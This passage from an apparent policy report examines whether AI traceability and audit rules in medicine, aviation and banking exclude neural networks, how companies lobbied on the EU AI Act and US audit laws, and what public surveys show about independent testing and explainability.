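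ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026) reports that, alongside the acne pilot, Utah added pilots for prescription refills and for care plans in pelvic floor therapy. The state runs them by relaxing its rules for approved companies for one to three years. The main obstacle seems to have been the law that reserves prescribing for licensed professionals. That law would have stopped a readable model as well as a neural network, so the pilots aren't evidence that traceability rules had kept AI out of medicine.

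### Aviation: a link for every line of code

Makers of aircraft software normally follow DO-178C, a standard that American and European regulators accept. Engineers start with something the aircraft needs, such as a warning when the landing gear is still up at low altitude. They divide it into software requirements, then into more detailed ones, until a programmer can turn each into code.

They record the links in both directions. A reviewer can follow them forwards to find a requirement that nobody implemented, or backwards to find code that no requirement called for, which might do something unexpected in flight.

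How much of this a company must do depends on the worst that could happen if the software failed. At level A, a failure could destroy the aircraft. At level C, it could injure people or greatly increase the crew's workload, and at level E it would not affect safety. Companies must link the code to detailed requirements at levels A, B and C.

A neural network that finds the runway in camera images would break this chain. The program that runs the network is short and easy to trace. But the weights determine what the system recognises as a runway, and no engineer derived any of them from a requirement. *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), a presentation by the aviation standards bodies SAE International and EUROCAE, describes the resulting design as "not directly traceable to functional needs".

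The usual measure of thorough testing also doesn't work for neural networks. At levels A to C, engineers must show that their tests ran every statement in the program. Processing a single photograph runs nearly all of the statements in a neural network's code, so the tests would score very well even if none of them covered rain.

### Learning assurance

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) proposed a replacement called *learning assurance* in a series of concept papers, the second of which appeared in March 2024. Learning assurance is the set of planned steps a developer takes to be confident enough that it has found and corrected errors in the learning process. The trained network must also meet its requirements on new data and cope with disturbances.

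For the runway network, the work could go as follows:

1. The engineers define the conditions in which the network may operate, for example daylight approaches to paved runways with at least five kilometres of visibility.
2. They collect images that represent all those conditions, and record where each image came from and who labelled it.
3. They train the network on some of the images and test it on others, including images with glare or a dirty lens.
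4. They freeze the network and check that it performs equally well on the aircraft's own hardware.
5. After approval, the operator monitors its performance and keeps data for accident investigators.

Developers now trace requirements to datasets and test results, and they still use ordinary links to trace them to the code that does the arithmetic. According to an EASA (2026) paper for Asian and Pacific aviation authorities, this is because developers may be unable to describe learned behaviour fully by dividing requirements into smaller ones, and nobody can assess the model separately from its data and training.

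EASA's concept paper still treats explainability as a key property of any safety-related AI system. Engineers and accident investigators need detailed information about the model, while pilots need explanations brief enough to use in flight. But EASA also accepts that developers may not always be able to explain how a model reaches its outputs, and asks them to deal with the remaining risk in other ways. For instance, a conventional program could reject the network's estimate of the runway's position whenever it disagreed with satellite navigation.

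EASA's regulations and the SAE and EUROCAE standard are both unfinished. *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, 2026) reports that EASA published its first proposed regulations in November 2025 and took comments until March 2026, but had not responded to them by September. A second proposal will apply the general rules to particular parts of aviation. The SAE and EUROCAE committee received about 1,800 comments on its first ballot. It had planned to publish the standard in June 2026, but EUROCAE's *WG-114* page now gives a target of 31 December.

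The draft standard is "based on performance" and uses thresholds and acceptable error rates. It would apply up to level C, where the existing standard requires tracing down to the code. The committee is therefore willing to give up line-by-line tracing of learned behaviour for some functions whose failure could hurt people.

### What remains excluded from aircraft

EASA will initially reject networks at levels A and B, because it has little operational experience with them and no accepted way to show that they comply. Networks that learn from unlabelled data are limited to level D or lower. The first issue of the SAE and EUROCAE standard also leaves out reinforcement learning. A EUROCAE report on that subject is due in June 2027.

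EASA also rules out learning in flight. It told the trade publisher Halldale, for *Navigating the Runway*, that developers must train networks offline and introduce each update through a controlled and documented change. This resembles the approach to medical devices with frozen networks. A network that adjusted its weights during a flight would no longer be the one engineers had tested, and two aircraft of the same type might soon behave differently.

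EASA (2026) has begun to explore more ambitious systems. The third issue of its concept paper, released for comment in June, covers reinforcement learning and operations with no person present. But Andrew Mitchell, head of training at the flight school FTE Jerez, told Halldale that EASA expects no approvals before 2035 for systems that carry out actions themselves under a pilot's oversight.

The European Cockpit Association, which represents pilots, wants stricter rules. It told Halldale that black boxes are unsuitable for safety-critical use if people can't understand or track their inputs, processing and decisions, and that AI should meet the same standards as any other system. Taken literally, this would exclude most neural networks even at level C. EASA instead accepts performance tests and outside safeguards when people can't fully understand a network.

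Aviation has no public list like the FDA's. EASA's 2024 concept paper works through several examples, including a visual landing system from Daedalean, automatic taxiing with Boeing, and software that looks for damage in X-ray images of aircraft parts. EASA used these examples to try out its guidance, so they don't count as approvals. In September 2026, EASA chose ten of 50 AI projects as finalists for a competition. One finalist helps a crew compare options in an emergency or other difficult situation but leaves the decision to the pilot.

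Neural networks are easier to introduce in aviation work on the ground. In its 2026 paper, EASA suggests that a tool may not need qualification if someone fully and independently verifies its output. A maintenance company could use a network to mark possible cracks if an inspector still examined every part. Checking every part would reduce the work saved, but the network's mistakes would be much less likely to reach an aircraft.

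### Banking: validation by people who didn't build the model

In April 2011 the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks, issued guidance that bankers call SR 11-7. It concerned *model risk*, the danger that a bank loses money or makes bad decisions because a model is wrong or staff misuse it. The guidance expected enough documentation for an outsider to understand how a model worked, and a review of its theory and assumptions by people who hadn't developed it. It did not require banks to link code to requirements.

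This suited traditional scorecards. A reviewer could ask why ten years at one address earned an applicant 30 points, and the developer could defend the number or change it. If reviewers insisted on the same defence for every relationship in a neural network, they would have to reject the network.

The regulators replaced SR 11-7 on 17 April 2026. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) still recommends examining the theory behind some models, but allows that "interpretability measures or benchmarking to other models" may be more practical for others. If the bank in the example followed the guidance, validation of its lending network would have three parts:

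- **Conceptual soundness.** The validators would question the choice of data and the design. They might point out that the 100,000 old applications include only people who got loans, so the network never learned from those the bank turned away. They could also compare its scores with those of a simple scorecard and investigate the largest differences.
- **Outcomes analysis.** They would compare predictions with what borrowers did. Among 1,000 borrowers with a score of 0.05, about 50 should default. If 80 did, chance would be a very unlikely explanation, and the bank might have to retrain the network.
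- **Ongoing monitoring.** They would repeat such checks as customers and the economy changed, and restrict or replace the network if it got worse.

A bank's validators need expertise, independence and enough influence to get the model changed. Validation normally comes before first use, but in urgent cases a bank may use the model before validating it, with tighter limits. If the bank bought its network from a supplier that kept the code and data secret, it would still have to learn what it could about the design and check the results itself.

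The new guidance mainly addresses banks with more than $30 billion in assets. Regulators won't criticise a bank merely for departing from it, but they can still act if poor control of models leads to unsafe practices or breaks the law. *Federal Banking Agencies Issue Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), a memo by the law firm Sullivan & Cromwell, describes the revision as giving banks more flexibility.

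Generative AI and agents are outside its scope because the regulators consider them too new and fast-changing. It would cover the bank's lending network but not its mortgage chatbot. The exclusion doesn't prohibit the chatbot, but the bank must decide for itself which controls are appropriate. According to KPMG (2026), the regulators plan to ask for information about banks' AI models, including these newer kinds.

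### Which models banks use

Banks used neural networks long before SR 11-7. In 1992, HNC Software introduced Falcon, which uses them to detect fraudulent card payments. FICO later bought HNC and still sells Falcon. Fraud detection suits neural networks because a bank can soon find out whether a payment was genuine, and a customer whose card is blocked can usually resolve the problem by phone.

Neural networks have also reached credit scoring. In 2018 the credit bureau Equifax announced a network constrained so that each input could push the score in only one direction. A higher card balance, for example, could raise the estimated risk but never lower it. This constraint makes it easier to identify the factors that counted against an applicant, which American lenders need for their refusal notices.

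Surveys provide little evidence about credit models because they often combine all of a firm's uses of AI. In a 2024 survey by the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority, 75% of responding British financial firms already used AI. Only 34% said they fully understood the AI they used, while 46% said they understood it partly, often because another company had supplied it. Firms evidently adopt models they don't fully understand, but these figures don't show how many use neural networks to decide on loans.

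Even if few lenders used neural networks, model-risk rules might not be the reason. Interpretable models often do about as well on tables of loan data, and they make it easier to explain why a loan was refused.

### When performance can replace tracing

The philosopher Alex John London argued in 2019 that doctors already prescribe some treatments whose mechanism nobody fully understands, because trials have shown that they work. The FDA could judge LumineticsCore similarly, by comparing its answers with those of experts on the same patients. Banks can compare predicted defaults with real ones, although they have to wait to see which borrowers repay.

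This approach becomes impractical when failures have to be extremely rare. Aviation regulators generally want the chance of a failure that would destroy an airliner to be below one in a billion per flight hour. Showing that by testing alone would take about three billion failure-free hours. For the less serious failures associated with level C, the usual limit is one in 100,000 per flight hour. Testing for that would take about 300,000 failure-free hours, or a year's flying for 100 airliners.

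The cut-off at level C is consistent with this arithmetic, though EASA doesn't give it as the reason. Flight hours can't establish that conventional software is reliable enough either, which is largely why the industry came to rely on tracing and review. A neural network at level A would therefore lack both kinds of evidence. Mathematical proofs might provide some of the missing evidence for small networks, such as the collision-avoidance networks that Katz and colleagues studied in 2017, but not yet for a network that has to recognise any runway in any weather.

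The claim that neural networks are incompatible with traceability rules is therefore strongest where a rule requires tracing down to the code and doesn't accept tests instead. Regulators in medicine and banking rarely had to drop such a rule, because they had never applied one to each line of a model.

### Systems that nobody submitted

The 1,614 authorised devices show that the FDA's rules don't exclude neural networks as a class, but the list doesn't record how many developers gave up on a device or never tried to build one. The Medical Futurist's *The Current State Of Over 1600 FDA-Approved, AI-Based Medical Devices* (2026) reports that none of the listed devices uses generative AI or a large language model. Companies may have expected the FDA to reject such products. They may also have preferred to sell tools that take notes or answer general questions, which often don't need FDA authorisation.

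The concentration of AI devices in radiology is just as hard to interpret. AuntMinnie's *Radiology dominates thirty years of FDA AI device approvals* describes a study that found few AI devices in many specialties that treat large numbers of Americans. Strict rules could be part of the reason, but radiology also had millions of digital images for training models, and a new radiology device can usually be compared with an older one.

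Aviation offers more direct evidence that the rules influence what developers attempt. EASA observed in its 2024 concept paper that high safety standards were pushing some applicants towards AI based on explicit knowledge and logic. Those companies changed their designs before any regulator could reject a neural network, so a count of rejected applications would not include them either. To measure the effect, researchers would have to ask companies which projects they dropped and why, and some companies would be reluctant to answer.

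## Do businesses accept these requirements?

Most of the business groups that commented on traceability accept that AI developers should keep records. They object more to explaining whole systems to laypeople, letting outsiders see their code, and facing deadlines before the technical standards are ready. A few of the largest AI developers support compulsory audits. But many companies disclose little when disclosure is voluntary or unenforced.

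### Replies to the 2018 draft

Several trade associations commented in detail on the draft guidelines of the High-Level Expert Group on AI. ETNO (2019), which represents European telecoms operators, asked the group to clarify what it meant by traceability and auditability, but still wrote that developers should "keep track of the decisions made and the information fed to the system", partly to improve later decisions. ETNO's own members would have had to keep this record, which is roughly an event log.

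Banks were more worried. The draft's passage on traceability also said that laypeople should be able to understand the "causality" of an algorithm's decision-making, which goes well beyond keeping records. AFME, an association of banks and other firms in wholesale financial markets, replied in *European Commission HLEG on AI Draft Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI* (2019) that some algorithms as a whole cannot be explained to laypeople, although single decisions sometimes can. It proposed that a firm's managers and control staff understand the technology well enough to oversee it. AFME also argued that some opacity is useful in systems that detect financial crime, presumably because criminals could exploit a full explanation. It wanted the guidelines to stay voluntary.

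GSMA (2019), which represents mobile operators, made the simplest form of the incompatibility claim when it warned that making "absolute transparency" a condition would "rule out deep learning". But in the same reply, it wrote that people can explain the decisions of neural networks to some extent, even though the networks themselves are hard to explain. It suggested that people should oversee the choice of data, the targets and the results, all of which a development record can cover.

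CEC's *AI ethics guidelines* (2019) presents the view of European managers, who are more likely to use AI systems than to sell them. They broadly supported the draft guidelines but warned that algorithms that reinforce their own earlier decisions could illegitimately narrow people's options, particularly without traceability measures.

The strongest opposition came from the Center for Data Innovation, the think tank that had published Wallace and Castro's criticism of the GDPR. It is affiliated with the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, whose donors have included large technology companies. Its *Recommendations to the EU High Level Expert Group on Artificial Intelligence* objected that the draft "overemphasizes the importance of auditability and explainability". The center feared that companies would have to reveal their source code and that competitors would copy it. It instead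 proposed "algorithmic accountability", under which the operator uses various controls to verify that an algorithm works as intended and to correct harmful outcomes. Auditability, by contrast, requires someone independent to do the checking.

None of the four associations raised trade secrets. The think tank's fear also depends on an audit making the code public, but an inspector can examine code in confidence. A competitor who saw a neural network's source code without its weights would find out little about what the system had learned.

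### What would compliance cost?

When the European Commission proposed the AI Act in 2021, it estimated that the provider of an average high-risk system costing €170,000 would spend €6,000 to €7,000 on meeting the requirements and another €3,000 to €7,500 on having compliance verified. If the bank's lending network were such a system, the total would be 5% to 9% of its cost. The bank would also spend €5,000 to €8,000 a year on staff to oversee it.

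These figures assume that companies already do much of the work. A supporting study for the Commission, led by the Brussels think tank CEPS, calculated the cost for a company that did none of it:

| Requirement | Estimated cost per system |
|---|---|
| Training data | €2,763 |
| Documentation and record-keeping | €4,390 |
| Information for users | €3,627 |
| Human oversight | €7,764 |
| Accuracy and robustness | €10,733 |
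| Total | €29,277 |

The total is about 17% of €170,000. Documentation and record-keeping account for 15% of that total, so the duties most closely related to traceability are among the cheaper ones. The study separately listed the cost of a quality management system, meaning written procedures for design, testing and correcting faults. A company without one would need €193,000 to €330,000 to set it up and about €71,000 a year to maintain it.

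In a 2021 report for the Center for Data Innovation, Benjamin Mueller used the study's figures to reach a far more alarming result. He estimated that the Act would cost the European economy €31 billion over five years and reduce AI investment by almost 20%. A small or medium-sized company with one high-risk system might have to pay up to €400,000, about the cost of setting up the most expensive quality management system and running it for a year.

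Researchers from the CEPS study objected that the 17% applied only to companies starting from nothing, and only to high-risk systems, which they expected to be about a tenth of all AI systems. If a tenth of AI spending rose by 17%, total spending would rise by 1.7%. The €400,000 is also a poor guide for the bank, because the Act largely accepts the internal controls that financial law already requires. But the figure could be realistic for a small software company entering its first regulated market, and such a company would have few products to spread the cost over.

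Both estimates are forecasts made in 2021, before lawmakers added the rules on general-purpose models. Nobody can yet check the forecasts against companies' actual spending, because the high-risk duties don't apply until December 2027.

### The campaign for a delay

On 3 July 2025, more than 40 chief executives of European companies, including Airbus, ASML, Mercedes-Benz and the AI developer Mistral, asked the Commission to "stop the clock" for two years on the duties for both high-risk systems and general-purpose models. They complained that the rules were unclear and overlapping. The next day a Commission spokesman said there would be no pause. Roland Busch, the head of Siemens, had declined to sign because he wanted lawmakers to change the rules, not just delay them.

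The Commission proposed a delay after all in November 2025, mainly for high-risk systems. It also proposed giving providers of existing generative AI systems six more months to start marking AI-generated content. The duties for general-purpose models had already taken effect in August.

DIGITALEUROPE's *AI omnibus* (2026), a position paper by a trade association for the technology industry, is useful because it separates the two kinds of objection. It asked lawmakers to adopt the delay quickly as a separate law and to debate the content of the Act afterwards. Some of its main requests were:

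| Request | Reason given | Would finished standards remove the objection? |
|---|---|---|
| Postpone the high-risk duties to fixed dates | Standards, guidance and national authorities weren't ready | Yes |
| End authorities' right to see source code | Risks to security and intellectual property, with little benefit for supervision | No |
| Abolish the registers of high-risk systems | Extra work, and a target for attackers | No |
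| Let deployers refuse to share logs for monitoring after launch | The logs may be confidential | No |
| End the Commission's power to write its own technical specifications | They would undermine investment in standards | No |

The first objection was well founded. The logging standard, for example, was still a draft in June 2026. DIGITALEUROPE added that companies usually need at least 12 months to implement a standard after the EU formally recognises it. The final law set the dates the association wanted, December 2027 and August 2028, but lawmakers kept the delay in the same package as the other changes.

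The last request fits less well with the first. The Act lets the Commission write specifications when standards are late or inadequate, which could have shortened the wait. DIGITALEUROPE's concern about companies' investment in standards is understandable, but companies also help write the standards and would have less influence over the Commission's text.

For high-risk systems, the Act allows authorities to demand source code only when documentation and testing have proved insufficient. This weakens DIGITALEUROPE's argument that existing documentation and audits make access to the code largely unnecessary. The request about logs could harm traceability more, because a provider that doesn't receive its customers' logs may not notice that its network has become less accurate.

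DIGITALEUROPE doesn't argue that neural networks are impossible to document or log. It even objects that the Act could leave companies without records that other laws require them to keep for audits. The Act lets companies use sensitive personal data, such as ethnicity, to find and correct bias, but requires them to delete it afterwards.

### Support for compulsory audits

OpenAI endorsed the Illinois audit law and called it "one of the strongest frontier AI safety laws in the country", as quoted in Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* (2026). The company published a governance framework designed to meet the requirements of California, New York and Illinois on the day the Illinois House passed the bill. Industry trade groups opposed the bill, according to da Costa's *America's Toughest AI Safety Law Just Passed in Illinois*.

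Two years earlier, OpenAI had opposed SB 1047, a California bill that would also have required yearly third-party audits. It argued that the federal government should regulate advanced models. The bill would also have required developers to be able to shut their models down, and would have let the state sue them over serious harm. OpenAI may have objected to those provisions rather than the audits, or it may have since changed its mind.

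Anthropic's record is harder to interpret. In June 2026 its chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for mandatory testing of advanced models. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) predicted that critics would accuse the company of using strict rules to protect its own dominance. According to The Decoder, the company's policy framework would have required the largest developers to hire an independent evaluator with no financial ties to them. It also proposed rating evaluators and assigning them to companies, so that a company couldn't choose the most lenient one.

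In October, Politico published a confidential draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. The bill would also have required independent evaluations, but with much weaker rules for the evaluators. *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that evaluators would register with the Commerce Department and could take payment from the developer as long as it didn't depend on the result. They would have to report an imminent risk within 72 hours. *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* (Hashim, 2026) adds that evaluators could certify themselves and that the department could never set standards for them.

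Charlie Bullock of the legal research group LawAI expects auditors under such a system to compete by offering the cheapest and least troublesome audits. This is a serious objection because developers choose their own auditors, and a strict auditor might find no customers. The FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan bill that two members of the House of Representatives introduced in July, would instead set standards and licensing requirements for evaluators.

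Safety groups also objected that, after a bad evaluation, the Commerce Department could block a model only by convincing a federal court that the model posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of catastrophe. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode pointed out that the draft required the court to consider the harm of blocking the model but not the harm of leaving it in use. The draft would also override state laws on frontier AI, including the Illinois audit law, though the FRONTIER Act would do much the same. Hashim found some improvements over the FRONTIER Act, including better provisions on company security.

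Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal affairs team, replied that the draft translated the company's published ideas into legislative language and didn't include everything the company wants in law (Mowshowitz, 2026, *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*). He conceded that the wording on state laws was "not precise enough" and promised to revise it. Anthropic may have weakened its proposals to win votes, which is common in lawmaking. But the draft left out the safeguard against lenient evaluators that the company had recommended four months earlier.

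In November, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, proposed a new set of principles for AI legislation.

### Who signed the European code of practice

Companies can also show their position by accepting commitments before they have to. In July 2025 the Commission published a voluntary code of practice for general-purpose models, written by independent experts, with chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. Companies that don't sign it must still meet the underlying duties in the AI Act and show in some other way that they comply.

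About 25 companies were on the Commission's first list of full signatories in August 2025, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. Mistral had asked for a two-year pause weeks earlier, so a company can lobby against a deadline and still prepare to meet it. Google signed but warned that requirements exposing trade secrets could slow model development in Europe.

Meta refused to sign the code. Joel Kaplan, its head of global affairs, said the code created legal uncertainties and went far beyond the AI Act. Elon Musk's xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, not the one on how to document a model. None of the leading Chinese developers was among the signatories.

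Signing doesn't necessarily make a company more open to the public. The transparency chapter provides a standard form for the development record, but authorities receive the completed form only on request, and companies don't have to publish it.

### How much developers publish

The Foundation Model Transparency Index, by researchers at Stanford and other universities, measures what developers tell the public. It awards up to 100 points, one for each item a company discloses, such as the sources of its training data or the computing power it used.

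| Edition | Developers | Average score | Highest score |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | 10 | 37 | Meta, 54 |
| May 2024 | 14 | 58 | BigCode, 85 |
| December 2025 | 13 | 41 | IBM, 95 |

Part of the rise in 2024 came from a change of method. For the first edition, the researchers searched for public information themselves. For the second, they asked developers to submit reports, in which many disclosed new facts. For the third, the researchers changed many of the questions and some of the companies, so the fall to 41 doesn't prove that the industry became that much more secretive.

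Some companies' scores fell sharply between the second and third editions, Meta's from 60 to 31 and Mistral's from 55 to 18. Midjourney and xAI each scored only 14. Mistral had signed the code of practice and Meta hadn't, yet Mistral scored lower, so signing was evidently a poor guide to public disclosure. IBM's score of 95 suggests that commercial developers can disclose far more than most do, although IBM mainly sells to businesses, which may demand more documentation than consumers do.

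Like Islam and Zaman's comparison of model reports, the index covers only what companies publish, so a low score doesn't show that a company keeps poor records.

### New York City's hiring audits

Since July 2023, New York City's Local Law 144 has required an independent bias audit, no more than a year old, from any employer that relies heavily on software to choose whom to hire or promote. The employer must also post a summary of the audit online and tell applicants that it uses the software. But employers decide for themselves whether the law applies to them.

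If the software recommends 40% of the men who apply and 30% of the women, the women's *impact ratio* is 30 / 40 = 0.75. The auditor does the same calculation for racial and ethnic groups. Nobody has to explain why the software preferred one applicant to another, so a neural network is as easy to audit as a checklist. The law doesn't set a minimum ratio, so an employer can comply however low its ratios are.

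In *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright and colleagues report that 155 student investigators searched the websites of 391 employers for the required documents. The students found audit reports from only 18 employers (under 5%) and notices to applicants from 13.

The other 373 didn't necessarily break the law, since some may not use such software and others may have decided that it doesn't influence their decisions enough for the law to apply. An outsider can't tell these employers from those that ignored the law, which is why the researchers called the result "null compliance". An employer with a poor ratio also has a reason to conclude that the law doesn't apply, because a published audit could help a rejected applicant sue for discrimination.

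The state comptroller reviewed the city's enforcement in December 2025 and called it ineffective. The responsible department had received only two complaints in two years. Three quarters of the reviewers' test calls to the city's helpline about hiring software went to the wrong place. The department had checked 32 companies and found one problem, but the comptroller's staff found at least 17 possible violations at the same companies.

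The difficulty of understanding neural networks therefore doesn't explain why so few audits have been published. The law's vague scope and weak enforcement are more likely explanations.

### Why a large developer may want audits

An audit costs a large company a much smaller share of its revenue than a small one. Suppose a thorough audit of an advanced model costs $2 million. That would be 0.01% of revenue for a developer that brings in $20 billion, 0.4% for one that brings in $500 million, and 20% for one that brings in $10 million. If a law required the same audit from all three, the largest developer might welcome it partly because it would hurt the smallest.

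This explanation doesn't fit the Illinois law very well, because developers with revenue of $500 million or less don't need an audit. Lawfare notes that Amodei has also repeatedly argued for fewer hurdles for smaller companies that don't work at the frontier. The law could still affect smaller developers indirectly if customers such as banks began to expect an audit from every supplier.

Large developers have other reasons to support audits. Some already let outside evaluators examine their models, so a law would impose on their competitors a cost they already accept. A favourable report can reassure customers and may help in court. Companies also prefer similar rules across states, and OpenAI welcomed the three state laws as the beginning of "a de facto national framework". The Illinois audit may also be easier to accept because of what it covers. The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human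 Rights' *Show Your Work* (2026) points out that auditors check whether companies comply with their own standards.

A company can have all these motives and still sincerely want audits. Public endorsements are weak evidence of its reasons, because it risks almost nothing by making them. Support for a rule that hurt the company more than its competitors, such as having a regulator choose its auditor, would be stronger evidence. Private lobbying is also better evidence than public statements, which is why the leaked draft damaged Anthropic's credibility. OpenAI's position is harder to judge because its president, Greg Brockman, helped fund Leading the Future, a political group that campaigns against a patchwork of state AI laws, although he did so personally, not for the company.

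Two later tests could provide stronger evidence of whether developers accept the requirements. If Congress considers overriding the Illinois law, the law's supporters in the industry will have to decide whether to defend the audits or accept something weaker in exchange for a single national rule. If the law survives, the first audits can begin in 2028, and each developer will choose its own auditor. A developer that wants a real check could hire a demanding auditor, give it access to the model's weights and publish its criticism with few redactions. The law doesn't clearly require access to the weights, so granting it would be a better sign of sincerity than the endorsement was.

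## Does the public want these requirements?

In recent surveys, most people want independent experts to test AI systems, and most want AI decisions to come with explanations. But when researchers make people choose between an explanation and a more accurate decision, many prefer accuracy, especially in medicine. It is less clear whether audits would help laypeople accept AI, as the 2018 draft guidelines assumed, because most of the evidence is about what people say they would do.

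### Support for independent testing

In a 2025 Gallup survey reported in Vigers and Lall's *Americans Prioritize AI Safety and Data Security*, 72% of American adults said that independent experts should test AI systems for safety before release. Only 48% said the government should do this, and 37% said each company should. Respondents could evidently choose more than one answer.

Verasight's *Americans want better AI safety guardrails* (2026) found even broader support among 1,690 American adults in June 2026. Of those surveyed, 89% supported requiring independent review of the most powerful systems before deployment, and 11% opposed it. The four published answers, from strong support to strong opposition, add up to 100%, so the survey seems to have had no option for people without an opinion.

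Distrust of the companies probably explains part of this support. In the same survey, 43% thought the rules AI companies propose for themselves mainly benefit the companies, and 9% thought they mainly protect the public. In a Quinnipiac University poll of 1,202 American adults in September 2026, 74% didn't trust the leaders of AI companies, according to Claims Journal's *AI Safety Measures Widely Backed by Most Americans, Poll Finds* (2026). A large majority wanted companies to be required to meet independent safety benchmarks, even if this slowed development.

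Republicans, who often oppose regulation, broadly agree. The Hill's *Majority of Republicans support mandatory AI testing* (2026) describes a poll by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation in which 71% of Republican voters preferred mandatory testing, 17% voluntary testing and 12% no testing before release.

### How the wording changes the answer

The best evidence on wording comes from the AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026). The institute, a policy group that often polls on AI regulation, questioned 1,007 likely American voters in June 2026. They came from online panels that people join voluntarily, so they may differ from other voters in ways that weighting can't correct. The institute put the question of federal oversight in eight ways, including these five:

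| Question | For oversight | Against, or for the alternative |
|---|---|---|
| Mandatory standards or no regulation? | 78% | 8% |
| Support or oppose mandatory safety testing before release? | 71% | 13% |
| Required or voluntary government review? | 65% | 22% |
| Government-led or company-led standards? | 62% | 24% |
| Support or oppose national-security testing by the federal government? | 59% | 23% |

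The wording probably raised support for standards in the first result, because the option in favor of standards referred to preventing bioweapons, while the option without regulation made users responsible for any illegal activity. Support was lowest when the government would do the testing, which fits the Gallup result that people prefer independent experts.

The alternative offered can matter even more. When the only other choice was no regulation, 63% of the voters chose a temporary ban on systems more powerful than today's, but only 21% chose the ban when the other choice was mandatory standards. A campaigner could therefore truthfully cite the survey as evidence that most voters want a ban or that most reject one.

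British results vary similarly. CIR Magazine's *Public support independent AI regulation* reports that 89% of the British public supported an independent AI regulator with enforcement powers. Support was lower in an earlier survey that asked who should be most responsible for the safe use of AI, where 58% chose an independent regulator and the same share chose the companies.

These questions are mostly about testing powerful systems, so they don't show whether people want a bank to keep logs of its loan decisions. A survey from August 2026 is more relevant. Rutgers University's *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge* (2026) reports that 76% of Americans want companies to disclose when AI makes decisions about customers, and fewer than 6% disagree. But a bank could disclose this in one sentence of its letter to the applicant, without keeping any logs.

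### Would an audit increase trust?

The largest international study is the University of Melbourne and KPMG's *Trust, attitudes and use of AI* (2025), which covered over 48,000 people in 47 countries in late 2024 and early 2025. It found that 70% thought AI regulation was necessary, ranging from 48% in India to 86% in Finland. The researchers also asked whether eight measures would make people more willing to trust an AI system. Independent third-party assurance came last, though 74% still agreed:

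| Measure | Would be more willing to trust the system |
|---|---|
| A right to opt out of having one's data used | 86% |
| Monitoring of accuracy and reliability | 84% |
| A human who can correct or override the output | 84% |
| Clear accountability if something goes wrong | 82% |
| Assurance by an independent third party | 74% |

This gives the 2018 assumption only limited support. People tend to agree with reassuring statements, and more than 80% of respondents agreed with each of the other seven. Respondents also had to predict their reaction to an audit they hadn't seen. Third-party assurance may have come last because few people know who would provide it or what the auditor would check.

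The study also found that people trusted AI more when they considered current safeguards sufficient and had confidence in the organisations that use AI. But 83% of respondents knew of no law or policy on AI in their country, while 43% on average called the safeguards adequate, so at least a quarter must have judged the rules adequate without knowing of any. People may approve of the rules because they already trust AI, in which case better rules wouldn't necessarily increase trust.

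In 2023 Scharowski and colleagues surveyed 302 people about certification labels for AI. The labels increased people's stated trust and willingness to use AI, particularly when the stakes were high. This is better evidence for the assumption than answers to a general question, but the participants responded to described situations and didn't have to rely on a system. A label from a lenient auditor might have increased trust just as much, since participants couldn't check the audit. If so, audits could increase acceptance without making AI safer.

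### When an explanation costs accuracy

Rudin's comparisons on loan data showed that providing an explanation doesn't always make a system less accurate, but people may sometimes have to choose between explanation and accuracy. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *How do people feel about AI?* (2025) reports a survey of 3,513 UK residents, drawn from a randomly recruited panel in autumn 2024. The researchers first told them that AI often aims to decide faster and more accurately than a human, but that an explanation may not always be possible. Of those surveyed, 62% then said that an explanation should always accompany a decision, and 8% considered accuracy more important. The previous survey, two years earlier, had much the same result.

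The 62% apparently includes 37% who thought humans should make the decisions and explain them. That leaves about 25% who would let an AI decide as long as somebody could explain the result. Much of the demand for explanations may therefore be opposition to automated decisions of any kind.

Nussberger, Luo and colleagues (2022), in *Public attitudes value interpretability but prioritize accuracy in Artificial Intelligence*, found nearly the opposite. They ran seven studies with 2,475 people in the United States and Britain. In the first few, participants rated how important it was for an AI to be explainable, even if it performed accurately. The average was about 3.7 out of 5 in representative samples from both countries. Participants considered explainability most important for uses such as reviewing parole, and least important for organising photographs. In another study, the ratings fell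 only slightly as the AI's accuracy rose from 60% to 90%.

In two further studies, participants used a slider to choose between an AI that was completely accurate but not at all explainable and one that was completely explainable but not at all accurate. They did this for five uses, including allocating vaccines, hiring and reviewing insurance claims. The average answer was on the accuracy side in both studies, the first with 112 people and the second with a representative sample of 1,344 Americans. People leaned further towards accuracy when the stakes were high or the resource was scarce, even though they had most wanted explanations under the same conditions.

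The preference for accuracy was modest. The published statistics imply that the average answer was only about a quarter of a standard deviation (a measure of how widely answers vary) from the midpoint, so many participants must have leaned towards explanation. The slider also made accuracy more appealing than it would be in most real choices, because an AI that is never right is useless however well it can be explained. Nussberger and colleagues concede that they may have increased the appeal of accuracy by defining it as making fewer mistakes. The stakes made very little difference when each participant saw only one version of a case.

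### The citizens' juries

In February 2019 two citizens' juries, in Manchester and Coventry, considered more realistic choices and had far more time. As van der Veer, Riste and colleagues (2021), in *Trading off accuracy and explainability in AI decision-making*, describe, each jury had 18 members, who roughly matched the English population and received £500 for five days. They questioned expert witnesses, discussed four cases in small groups and then voted anonymously for one of three systems:

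| Case | Less accurate than experts, full explanation | As accurate as experts, partial explanation | More accurate than experts, no explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosing a stroke | 0% | 14% | 86% |
| Matching kidneys to patients | 3% | 6% | 92% |
| Shortlisting job applicants | 19% | 56% | 25% |
| Deciding how to deal with an offender | 42% | 36% | 22% |

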